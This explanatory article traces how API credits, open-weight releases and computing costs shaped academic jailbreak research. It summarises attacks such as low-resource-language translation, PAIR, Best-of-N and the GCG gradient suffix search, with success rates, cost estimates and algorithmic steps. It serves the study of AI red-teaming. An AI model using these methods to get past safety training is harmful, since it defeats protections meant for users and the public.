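# How API credits, open-weight models and public computing shaped academic jailbreak research

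## Levels of access to a language model, and what each lets an attacker do

A jailbreak is an input to a language model, or a change to the model itself, that makes it answer requests its safety training taught it to refuse. Academic work on jailbreaks grew quickly in 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT brought such models to a mass audience. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists more than a dozen attack papers from that year, with methods ranging from prompts in rarely used languages to further training that removes a model's refusals. Researchers in these studies had different levels of access to the models. Some had a chat window, while others had the model's files on their own machines and could calculate which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more probable.

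### How a chat model replies, and how it refuses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding step then picks one token, usually with some randomness. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes 200 rounds.

Developers give chat models further training that rewards helpful answers and refusals of certain requests. A refusal is still only generated text. After a dangerous question, the training makes the opening tokens of "I can't help with that" more probable than those of an answer, and a jailbreak has to shift those probabilities. Commercial products also wrap the model in other software, so a refusal on the screen may come from a filter. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language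 Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, mention hidden instructions placed before the user's message and filters that alter the output, and note that an outsider cannot separate the model's behavior from that of the surrounding system.

Outsiders can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. They can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. A black-box attack sends inputs and reads outputs. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or its gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input or the parameters changes the output most, so an attacker can use it to work out which change to make instead of guessing.

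Researchers can treat an open-weight model as a black box, and many do. They can also apply white-box work to closed models indirectly, through transfer attacks, which they develop on one model and then use on another.

Papers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a human or automatic judge counts the attack as successful. ASRs from different judges are hard to compare, because a lenient judge may accept any reply that doesn't open with an apology, while a strict one requires a usable answer.

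### Five levels of access

An API is a paid interface through which a program sends text to a model running on the developer's computers. API credits are a prepaid allowance for using it, and developers sometimes give them to researchers for free.

| Level | What the researcher can read or change | Who pays for the computing | Can the developer see or stop the work? | Attacks that become possible |
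|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Reads replies; changes only the messages | The developer, or the researcher by subscription | Yes, through the account | Prompts and conversations written by hand |
| API text output | Reads replies in bulk; usually also sets the standing instructions and some decoding settings | The researcher per token, or the developer through credits | Yes, through the account | Automated black-box attacks, with thousands of prompts or a second model that rewrites failed ones |
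| Token probabilities | Also reads how probable some of the output tokens were | As for text output | Yes, through the account | Black-box search with a score, in which a prompt that fails can still count as a step forward |
| Fine-tuning service | Changes the parameters indirectly, by uploading training examples; cannot read them | The researcher per training job, or the developer through credits | Yes; the developer can also screen the training examples | Training that removes refusals from a closed model |
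| Downloadable weights | Reads and changes everything in the model | The researcher, the university or whoever lends the hardware | No, once the download is complete | White-box attacks: gradient search, edits to activations, unsupervised fine-tuning; transfer attacks on other models |

The rows can't be ranked strictly from least to most access. A fine-tuning customer can alter a model without seeing its internals, while token probabilities reveal a little about the internals but don't let the user change anything. The probabilities available are also limited. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now several generations old, that returns the full probability distribution or the probability of a token the user selects.

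The biggest change comes in the last row, where the cost shifts to the researcher and the developer can no longer see the work. Every level above it requires an account. Longpre and colleagues observe that this requirement gives AI developers more control over their critics than earlier internet companies had, because search engines don't require an account and posts on many social networks are public.

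*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, argues that black-box access, the weakest kind, is the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields evidence about how the system would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than this, because access to weights, activations and gradients allows stronger attacks. The two positions are compatible. A successful black-box attack proves that a product can be broken, but a failed one proves much less, since a stronger attack may exist that the tester had no means of finding.

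### Access before 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own account of the release, say the company held back the larger versions because it feared they would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

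Between those dates, outsiders who wanted a larger version needed an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI made four, with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some partners received the model itself, and others sampled from it through a secure interface. They studied human susceptibility to machine-written disinformation, use of the model by extremists, bias, and the detection of generated text. The standard contract required a progress update every four weeks, a manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds, and a paper containing a working attack would be the obvious candidate for refusal.

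Students at Brown University and the Technical University of Munich independently replicated GPT-2 despite its staged release, and the Brown group published its version. A later staged release, of the image generator Stable Diffusion, failed more abruptly. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's weights leaked in 2022, twelve days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

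When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights and sold access through an API. Access began with what The Next Web, in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), described as a free two-month private beta. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for the API in its launch post: revenue, the size of the models, and the ability to cut off misuse, which it could not do once other people had a copy of the model. VentureBeat, in *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, cited an estimate that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary university workstation had, so most academics would have needed somebody else's hardware even if OpenAI had published the weights.

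OpenAI also ran an academic access program, a forerunner of the researcher credits that it and Anthropic offer today. By September 2020 the program had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted, in OpenAI's words, "a very limited number of researchers". It prioritized work on fairness and representation, so OpenAI's preferences directly influenced the research agenda, although nobody outside the company can say how many applicants wanted to attack the model.

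On November 18, 2021, OpenAI ended the general waiting list for its API and opened it to developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). In the same post, it prohibited users from knowingly generating hate, harassment, violent content or malware, but offered to work with researchers who wanted to address such harms. Researchers could now get an account in minutes, but they could lose it for measuring how often an attack makes a model produce hateful text, because the experiment requires generating that text.

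Meta released OPT in May 2022 explicitly in response to API-only access. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that such access had kept researchers from learning how and why large models work, and had held back progress on robustness, bias and toxicity. They published versions from 125 million to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest, with 175 billion, on request to academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Researchers granted access to OPT-175B still needed expensive hardware to run it. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone fill 350 gigabytes, and storing them takes at least five of the 80-gigabyte processors on which Meta trained it.

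Zhang and colleagues compared their model, Meta's OPT-175B, with OpenAI's GPT-3 on hate-speech detection. On one test, with a handful of worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B scored 0.759 and GPT-3 scored 0.354 on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. They suspected that OPT-175B's training data, rich in unmoderated online discussion, had helped it, and that OpenAI's API had added safety controls on top of GPT-3. With only API access to GPT-3, they could not tell how much each had contributed.

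### An attack that needed the weights

Wallace, Feng and colleagues published *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* in August 2019, six months after the first GPT-2 release. They were looking for a short sequence of tokens that would push a model toward a chosen output whatever text followed it.

The search starts from a dummy trigger, such as the word "the" repeated, attached to a batch of example inputs. The program computes the loss $L$, a number that falls as the wanted output becomes more probable, and then the gradient of $L$ with respect to each trigger token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. For the token at position $i$, with embedding $e_i$, it looks through the vocabulary for the embedding $e'$ that makes

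$$(e' - e_i)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L$$

as small as possible. This is the swap that should lower the loss most, if the loss behaves roughly like a straight line near the current point. The program keeps the best few candidates at each position, checks them against the actual loss, and repeats until the trigger settles. The efficiency comes from the gradient: a single calculation ranks the entire vocabulary for a given position, about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's case. Someone who could only send prompts would have to try the candidates one by one, and without token probabilities would not even have a fine-grained score to compare them by.

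For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used thirty racist statements, written by hand, as the target and found a six-token trigger that looks like nonsense. When they drew 100 samples from the smallest model using the trigger, 63% contained an explicitly racist statement, compared with 2% in a control that used only one word from the trigger. The same trigger produced racist statements in 58% of samples from the next larger GPT-2, although they had not used that model in the search. (They give the two sizes as 117 and 345 million parameters; OpenAI's report lists the same releases as 124 and 355 million.) *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that the 2019 trigger also makes another company's model, the 350-million-parameter OPT, produce racist text without any adjustment.

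The trigger was not a jailbreak by the definition used here, because GPT-2 had no safety training and so no refusals to overcome. But the paper already contained much of the later research program, including the term "attack success rate" and a way to make attacks transfer better. On a reading-comprehension task, Wallace and colleagues computed triggers on two copies of a model, trained from different random starting points, instead of one. For "who" questions, the success rate fell from 48.3% to 34.4% on the model type under attack, but rose from 15.4% to 33.5% on one model not used in the search. Attackers whose real target is a closed model benefit from this tradeoff because they have to compute their triggers on other models.

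This attack needed GPT-2's weights, because the search relied on gradients and could not have run in this form through a sampling interface. But the search adapts a technique from 2018, before GPT-2 existed, and most of the paper concerns other models, built for sentiment analysis, logical inference and reading comprehension. The researchers also had more access to GPT-2 than they used. The weights of the second GPT-2 model had been public since May, but the researchers ran their search on the smallest model and only tested the result on the larger one. They do not explain the choice, though they mention limits on computing elsewhere in the paper.

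A year later the same division appeared within a single project. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often language models continue ordinary web sentences with toxic text. They tested GPT-3, which they accessed through OpenAI's academic program, alongside four other models. Given 25 attempts at a non-toxic prompt, GPT-3 produced something toxic at least once in 50% of cases, and GPT-2 in 48%. The second half of the study tested ways to reduce toxicity, and used only GPT-2. One of these methods uses gradients to alter the model's internal states during generation, which no API user could have done to GPT-3. The paper doesn't give access as the reason for dropping GPT-3, and computing demands were another possible reason. The gradient method took 14 seconds per generation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, and for budget reasons they ran it on a tenth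 of their prompts. Limited access can explain why GPT-3 is absent from the second half, but not why the study's measurements used the smallest GPT-2 months after the 1.5-billion-parameter version had become public.

Longpre and colleagues gathered the experiences of people who test AI systems and heard of a standing conflict. Researchers prefer to attack deployed products with millions of users, where a flaw does immediate harm, but rigorous work needs deeper access than those products usually allow. Researchers can change their question to suit the access they have, or seek the access their question requires. The published paper often looks the same either way, since a researcher might run a gradient attack on an open-weight model by choice or for lack of other access. The difference should show when access changes. If access decided which attacks academics studied, then after 2023 new kinds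 of attack should have appeared soon after each new model or service opened, and researchers should have moved on when something better became available. If the questions came first, researchers should already have been paying for access, applying for special access or building substitutes before anything opened, and some should have stayed with their old targets afterwards.

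## OpenAI's and Anthropic's credit programs, and attacks that only send prompts

Free API credits cover the cost of a researcher's experiments but give access only to the same public models that any paying customer can use. Credits could therefore have shaped jailbreak research only by funding studies that academics could not otherwise have afforded, so the cost of those studies matters as much as the terms of the grants.

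### What the two companies offer

OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of credits through its Researcher Access Program. The credits last 12 months and work with any of OpenAI's publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after a review ends, so someone who applies just after one review may wait more than four months. Applicants need an affiliation with a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and must work in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited money and institutional backing. It doesn't add credits to existing grants, so anyone who runs out has to apply again.

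Two of OpenAI's suggested topics cover jailbreaks. Under "misuse potential", OpenAI asks which kinds of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) would help developers deploy models responsibly. Under "robustness", it asks whether developers can train models to stay safe "even under adversarial inputs". OpenAI also lists interpretability, which includes how models work mechanistically and what concepts they use. API credits are poorly suited to that topic because they don't give researchers access to a model's activations. The same problem affects research into why jailbreaks work, and it recurs in the studies below.

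Anthropic's program is narrower in subject and similar in size. *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) limits it to AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Successful applicants normally receive $1,000, with larger awards in rare cases. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It receives thousands a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and answers only those it approves. It doesn't say how many it approves. The credits cover its standard models but not fine-tuning or nonpublic models, which Anthropic reserves for a small number of partners who test models before release. Researchers who use either company's credits must still follow that company's usage policies.

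Both programs have changed since the first jailbreak papers. Anthropic has given selected researchers access to its model Claude since 2022, before it sold Claude commercially, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. In an undated notice, apparently older than the current rules, Anthropic asked alignment researchers to email two or three sentences about their plans and promised an answer within a few business days, but didn't state an amount. Anthropic substantially revised the program in July 2024, and applicants now fill in a form. OpenAI reopened its own program to applicants on February 3, 2025, after changing it while applications were closed. The current terms therefore can't explain what academics did in 2023, although earlier versions might.

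### What $1,000 buys

Companies that sell API access charge one price for the tokens a customer sends and a higher one for the tokens the model generates. An experiment therefore costs

$$\text{cost} = \text{calls} \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}),$$

with the tokens counted per call and the prices per token.

At a hypothetical price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a call with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 1.2 cents. An attack that makes 60 calls for each of 100 harmful requests would cost $72 for its 6,000 calls, and a $1,000 grant would buy about 83,000 calls. Real prices differ widely between models and change often, so these figures are only a rough guide. Output accounts for five sixths of the cost, so a model that refuses in one sentence costs far less to attack than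 one that answers at length.

Many automated attacks also use an attacker model to write the prompts and a judge model to decide whether each reply counts as a success. Suppose both cost as much per token as the target. An attacker that reads 1,500 tokens of earlier attempts before writing each new 500-token prompt adds $96. A judge that reads 1,000 tokens and returns a ten-token verdict adds $25. This brings the cost of the experiment to $193, so the grant covers five such experiments. Researchers with suitable hardware can avoid the extra charges by running open-weight attackers and judges on their own machines.

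Reasoning models cost more to attack because they generate reasoning tokens before their visible answer. If the developer bills these tokens as output, 2,000 of them per call raise the target model's share of the cost from $72 to $312.

A grant also works only with the products of the company that gave it. OpenAI's credits can't pay for Claude, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's can pay for Google's Gemini. Researchers who want to compare the leading closed models, as most of the studies below do, need several grants or some money of their own.

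### What a few thousand replies could show in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an influential explanation of why jailbreaks work, using only replies from closed models. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways. In the first, competing objectives, the attacker makes a model's training to refuse conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, if the model follows a harmless-looking instruction to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. In the second, mismatched generalization, the attacker uses a skill that the model learned from its general training data but that the much smaller safety training never covered. A model may, for example, understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

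"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 through the companies' APIs. The paper assumed an attacker who could only type messages, as in a chat window, so the researchers used the APIs mainly for volume. They ran 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests and one harmless question, which produced 2,970 replies across the three models. They then tried the three best attacks on 317 more requests against GPT-4 and Claude, collecting another 2,536 replies, and labeled everything by hand.

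The strongest attack, a combination of several simple ones, got harmful, on-topic answers to 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. An attacker who could try every method on each request would have succeeded on all 32 with either model. On the larger set, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The labels don't record whether the answers were accurate. Popular role-play prompts from the internet never worked on Claude, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training gave little protection against other methods. Several of these prompts worked on about half the requests or more with GPT-4.

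An attack that encoded the request worked 34% of the time on GPT-4 but only 3% of the time on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to understand it. This comparison supports the idea of mismatched generalization particularly well, because the stronger model had gained a skill that its safety training did not cover. Still, Wei and colleagues could not examine the training data or internals of either company's models, and they acknowledged that their explanation had only indirect confirmation. They called for open replications of safety-trained models and for work with white-box access. Researchers still use their categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model may resist individually.

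Wei and colleagues say that "query and annotation cost" kept them from running every attack on the larger set. All 5,506 replies would cost $66 at the yardstick price of 1.2 cents each, and about $330 at five times that price. The three authors read and labeled thousands of disturbing replies themselves, which was probably a heavier burden than the query cost.

Three months later, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported an even simpler attack in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put harmful English requests into twelve other languages, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions. Four of the languages had little available text, four had a moderate amount, and four had a lot.

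GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. In Hmong and Guarani about two thirds of its replies were unclear, often because it identified or translated the text instead of answering it. Yong and colleagues' headline figure of 79% counts a request as a success if any of the four low-resource languages worked. Counted the same way, the rate was 22% for medium-resource languages and 11% for high-resource languages. They compared the 79% with 56% for a well-known role-play prompt, but the 79% allows four attempts per request and the 56% only one. No single language had a higher success rate than the role-play prompt.

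Including the English baseline and four rival attacks, the experiment took 8,840 calls to GPT-4, or about $106 at the yardstick price. Google charged $0.02 per thousand characters for translation, so translating the 6,240 foreign-language replies back into English would have cost about $250 if each had run to 2,000 characters.

Yong and colleagues also wanted to compare translation with GCG, a 2023 attack that uses gradients from open-weight models to search for a harmful suffix. The weights were available to download, but the computing needed for "expensive gradient-based prompt optimization" deterred them, so they quoted GCG's published result of 47% on an older version of GPT-4 instead of rerunning the attack.

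Interest in the subject outlasted the original model. Yong published a survey of multilingual safety research with other colleagues in 2025, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) examined the same kind of attack again.

Wei and Yong and their colleagues wrote or selected their attacks themselves. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used another language model to write them. In its method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt to achieve it. The program sends the prompt to the target model, and a judge model evaluates the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and evaluation, explains what to improve, and writes another prompt. In the July 2024 version of the paper, Chao and colleagues ran 30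 of these conversations for each goal, with at most three rounds in each, so no goal took more than 90 calls to the target.

On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-4, 51% against GPT-3.5, 73% against Gemini Pro, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% against Claude 2.1. Against the two open-weight models, it succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, which had little safety training, and 4% on Meta's Llama 2. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 calls on average. If each failure used all 90 calls, the whole GPT-4 test took about 5,800, close to the 6,000 in the $72 example.

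Chao and colleagues also found that a successful PAIR jailbreak of Vicuna took 34 seconds, less than three cents in API fees and 366 megabytes of ordinary memory. GCG took 1.8 hours per request on an A100, an expensive data-center processor, and used 72 gigabytes of its memory. The paper emphasizes that GCG makes about 256,000 queries per request, but this overstates the financial difference, because GCG runs those queries on the researcher's own hardware, with no fee for each one. PAIR's main advantage for a poorly equipped laboratory is that it needs no graphics processor.

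PAIR can attack closed models, but Chao and colleagues used open-weight models as its attacker and judge, mostly for reasons other than access. They chose Mixtral as the attacker, which broke Vicuna on 88% of requests, against 69% for GPT-3.5. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training got in the way and it followed the required format less well. To choose a judge, they compared six candidates with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%. They picked the open-weight Llama Guard, which agreed 76% of the time, because it rarely mistook a harmless reply for a jailbreak and other researchers could reproduce its verdicts exactly. Llama Guard also missed 47% of the replies that the experts considered jailbreaks, so the published success rates are probably too low.

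### An attack that needs thousands of samples

A year later, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) described a very simple attack that needed far more calls. A program makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until the target complies or the program has made *N* attempts. It uses no attacker model and doesn't learn from failures. The attack works because a model's replies vary, and the random changes make them vary more. When the researchers sent successful text prompts a second time, they worked only about 30% of the time.

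They used 159 requests and set *N* at 10,000 for text, which allows up to 1.59 million calls per model. GPT-4o served as the first judge, and people reviewed every reply that it flagged. Hughes and colleagues counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete. Their cost estimates, at 2024 prices, include the target and the judge:

| Target | Success at *N* = 100 | Cost | Success at *N* = 10,000 | Cost |
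|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

The costs rise almost exactly in proportion to *N*, even though the program stops working on a request once it succeeds. They therefore look like a unit price multiplied by *N*, and are better treated as rough estimates than as a record of spending.

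On these figures, the six full-length text runs cost about $9,400, more than nine standard grants would cover. The project also covered images and audio, with 7,200 samples per request, and repeated many runs with other settings. But the smallest version of the text experiment, with *N* at 100, costs about $94 for all six models and finds more than half of the jailbreaks found in the full run on most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

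Researchers on a small budget can also estimate what a larger one would find. Hughes and colleagues observed that success rates approximately follow

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that they fitted for each model. As *N* grows, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero and the success rate approaches 100%. With a curve fitted to the first 1,000 samples, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they underestimated it for the most vulnerable models. Runs of 1,000 samples on all six models would cost about $940. That would fit within a single grant if one company's credits worked on everyone's models.

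Hughes and colleagues thanked Anthropic for compute credits and for funding the three lead authors, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, for paying for computing. They also thanked two people for access to OpenAI's voice API and engineering support with it. This support went well beyond the public credit programs. Three of the paper's authors, including both senior advisers, worked at Anthropic, and nothing in the acknowledgments indicates that the credits came through the External Researcher Access Program. Even with this support, the team did not test a combined version of the attack on OpenAI's voice model because of the cost.

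Hughes and colleagues discovered the attack while testing models that accept speech. They consider it important to the method's development that the leading audio models were essentially black boxes, with no gradients or token probabilities to guide a search. They found an approach that needed neither, then applied it to text and images. The access available to them plausibly influenced the attack's design, and credits and other funding let them run it at scale.

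### What the acknowledgments reveal about credits

Only one of the studies considered here names OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, and its attack begins on an open-weight model. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered the pixels of images so that models that accept images would comply with harmful text requests. They computed the changes from the gradients of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, whose weights anyone can download. Such images usually fail on other models because they exploit peculiarities of the model used to compute them. FORCE looks for images that keep working under small disturbances, in the hope that they will also work on other models.

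The hope was only partly fulfilled. Lin and colleagues tested FORCE on the commercial models using three sets of 100 requests, with up to 100 images allowed per request. FORCE succeeded on 2%, 1% and 3% of requests with GPT-5, compared with 1%, 0% and 1% for a standard gradient method. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, FORCE succeeded on 10%, 6% and 19%. The GPT-5 differences of one or two requests per set are too small to show that FORCE works better on that model, though its advantage on several open-weight models was clearer.

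Lin and colleagues say that OpenAI's program partly supported the work, but not what the credits bought. The credits probably paid for calls to GPT-5, the only OpenAI model among their targets. Nearly every attack on GPT-5 failed, using almost all of its 100 attempts, so the main comparison would have taken about 59,000 calls. At the yardstick price, those calls would cost roughly $710, although images add input tokens and short refusals reduce output tokens. A grant of up to $1,000 would have been about the right size. The credits could not have produced the images, which required LLaVA's weights and a graphics processor. The team also had access to an Australian public supercomputer.

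| Study | Calls to closed models | Credits in the acknowledgments |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | About 5,500 to three models | None named; research grants and fellowships, some from companies |
| Yong and colleagues | 8,840 to GPT-4 | None named; thanks to Cisco for support |
| Chao and colleagues | About 5,800 to GPT-4, plus four other closed models | No acknowledgments before the references |
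| Hughes and colleagues | Up to 1.59 million per text model | Compute credits from Anthropic |
| Lin and colleagues | About 59,000 to GPT-5, plus two other closed models | OpenAI's Researcher Access Program |

A paper's failure to acknowledge credits is weak evidence that its authors had none, because the laboratory may have received them years earlier for another project or not thought them worth mentioning. The cost estimates are more informative because they hold whether or not the researchers had credits. Each of the three 2023 studies needed at most a few hundred dollars' worth of replies from any one model at the yardstick price, which a funded university group could pay. Free credits may have saved these groups some money, but the papers probably would have been written without them. The wait for credits also suggests that they weren't essential. PAIR finds a jailbreak in about half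 a minute, while an applicant to OpenAI can wait months for a decision, and Anthropic suggests that applicants who can't wait should buy credits.

Credits are more likely to have mattered in the two later studies, which by these counts made at least six times as many calls per model. Even there, they mostly affected how many samples the researchers could draw and which closed models they could include. Credits may matter more to people outside this comparison, such as a student with no grant or a researcher at a university that won't reimburse API bills. OpenAI says it wants to reach such applicants. The comparison covers only five finished papers, all with authors at well-known universities in rich countries, so it can't be used to estimate how many other people gave up.

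Cheap API access, whoever paid for it, helps explain why prompt-only attacks are popular. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which presents another such attack, attributes the interest in black-box methods partly to the powerful hardware that gradient attacks require. Yong and colleagues' decision not to rerun GCG fits this account, as does the fact that PAIR used 366 megabytes of ordinary memory while GCG used 72 gigabytes on a data-center processor. Low-cost replies also made Wei and colleagues' experiment practical, but their research question determined which models they tested. They chose GPT-4 and Claude because these were the most capable and most carefully safety-trained models available, and accepted that this made for a weaker test of their theory.

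## LLaMA, Vicuna and Llama 2, and attacks that use gradients

Researchers who wanted to compute a jailbreak instead of writing one by hand needed a model they could download that refused requests. At the start of 2023, they had few to choose from. They could download GPT-2 and OPT, but neither had safety training. ChatGPT refused requests but ran only on OpenAI's computers. By the end of July, researchers could download several chat models that refused requests, and they had a working method for attacking them.

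### How chat models became downloadable

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights for noncommercial research only, and approved applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly. The leak probably mattered less to academics than to others, because university researchers were among the people Meta had intended to approve, and the leak mostly spared them the application and the wait.

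LLaMA was a poor target for jailbreaks because it continued text, as GPT-2 did, and Meta had not trained it to refuse. At the end of March, a group from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities released Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that they had trained further on about 70,000 conversations shared online by ChatGPT's users. Vicuna learned to behave like a chat assistant and picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals. The group said that training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Meta's license didn't allow them to redistribute LLaMA, so they first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. Other academics soon made chat models from LLaMA, including Guanaco and Koala.

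Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size had a chat version, Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety with human feedback. Anyone who accepted the license could download the weights and use them commercially, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. The license prohibited certain uses, but Meta could not monitor what people did with their copies. Llama 2-Chat came close to the open replication of a safety-trained model that Wei and colleagues had called for earlier that month.

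### Why 7 billion parameters suited a university laboratory

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and those of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26. The smallest LLaMA and Llama 2 models therefore fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor with memory to spare. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, or two such processors, for its weights alone.

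A gradient attack needs memory beyond what the model itself takes up. To compute a gradient, the program runs the model forward, stores the intermediate results, and then works backward through them. It also tests many candidate prompts at once, each of which produces its own intermediate results. Chao and colleagues found that the gradient attack GCG used 72 gigabytes, close to the limit of one 80-gigabyte A100. Researchers with less memory can test fewer candidates at a time, but the attack takes longer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran a reduced version of GCG on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using one 48-gigabyte processor per run.

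Retraining a whole model takes considerably more memory than searching for a prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a gradient and several other numbers for every parameter, often about 16 bytes in all, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. A prompt search doesn't change the parameters, so it needs gradients only for the tokens it is allowed to change. A laboratory with one good processor could therefore use gradients to attack a model of this size even if it couldn't fine-tune one in the ordinary way.

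### How GCG finds a suffix

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) at the end of July. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, usually 20 tokens long, that makes the model more likely to comply. The suffix often looks like nonsense.

The program needs a number that shows whether one suffix is better than another. Let $r$ be the request, $s$ the suffix, and $t_1, \dots, t_H$ the tokens of a target reply. GCG minimizes the loss

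$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The target is only an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. A model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. To target a complete harmful answer, the attacker would have to write one first, even though many different answers would do. Zou and colleagues included the repetition because a suffix aimed at the first word alone could succeed by changing the subject to something harmless.

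There are too many possible suffixes to try them all. LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and there are 640,000 ways to replace just one token in the current suffix. GCG uses the gradient to shorten this list, ranking the tokens at each position with the same linear approximation that Wallace and colleagues used on GPT-2. The ranking can be badly wrong, because the approximation is reliable only for small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps, draws 512 of them at random, and runs the model on each one to get its actual loss. It adopts the swap with the lowest loss and repeats the process.

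The gradient takes up less than 1% of the computing in each step, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward pass, and each step has 512 forward passes to check the candidates. The gradient is useful for choosing which candidates to check.

Most of GCG's components were several years old. A 2020 method called AutoPrompt already combined gradients with exact checks, but at each step it considered replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. GCG considers replacements at all positions, and this small change had a large effect. Zou and colleagues used both methods, with the same number of candidates per step, to try to make models output 100 specific harmful strings word for word. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings with Vicuna-7B and 3% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%.

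### The price of 256,000 evaluations

A standard GCG run evaluates 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one suffix. Chao and colleagues timed such a run at 1.8 hours on an A100. At a hypothetical rental price of $2 an hour, the suffix would cost $3.60. Suffixes for 100 separate requests would cost $360 and take one processor seven and a half days.

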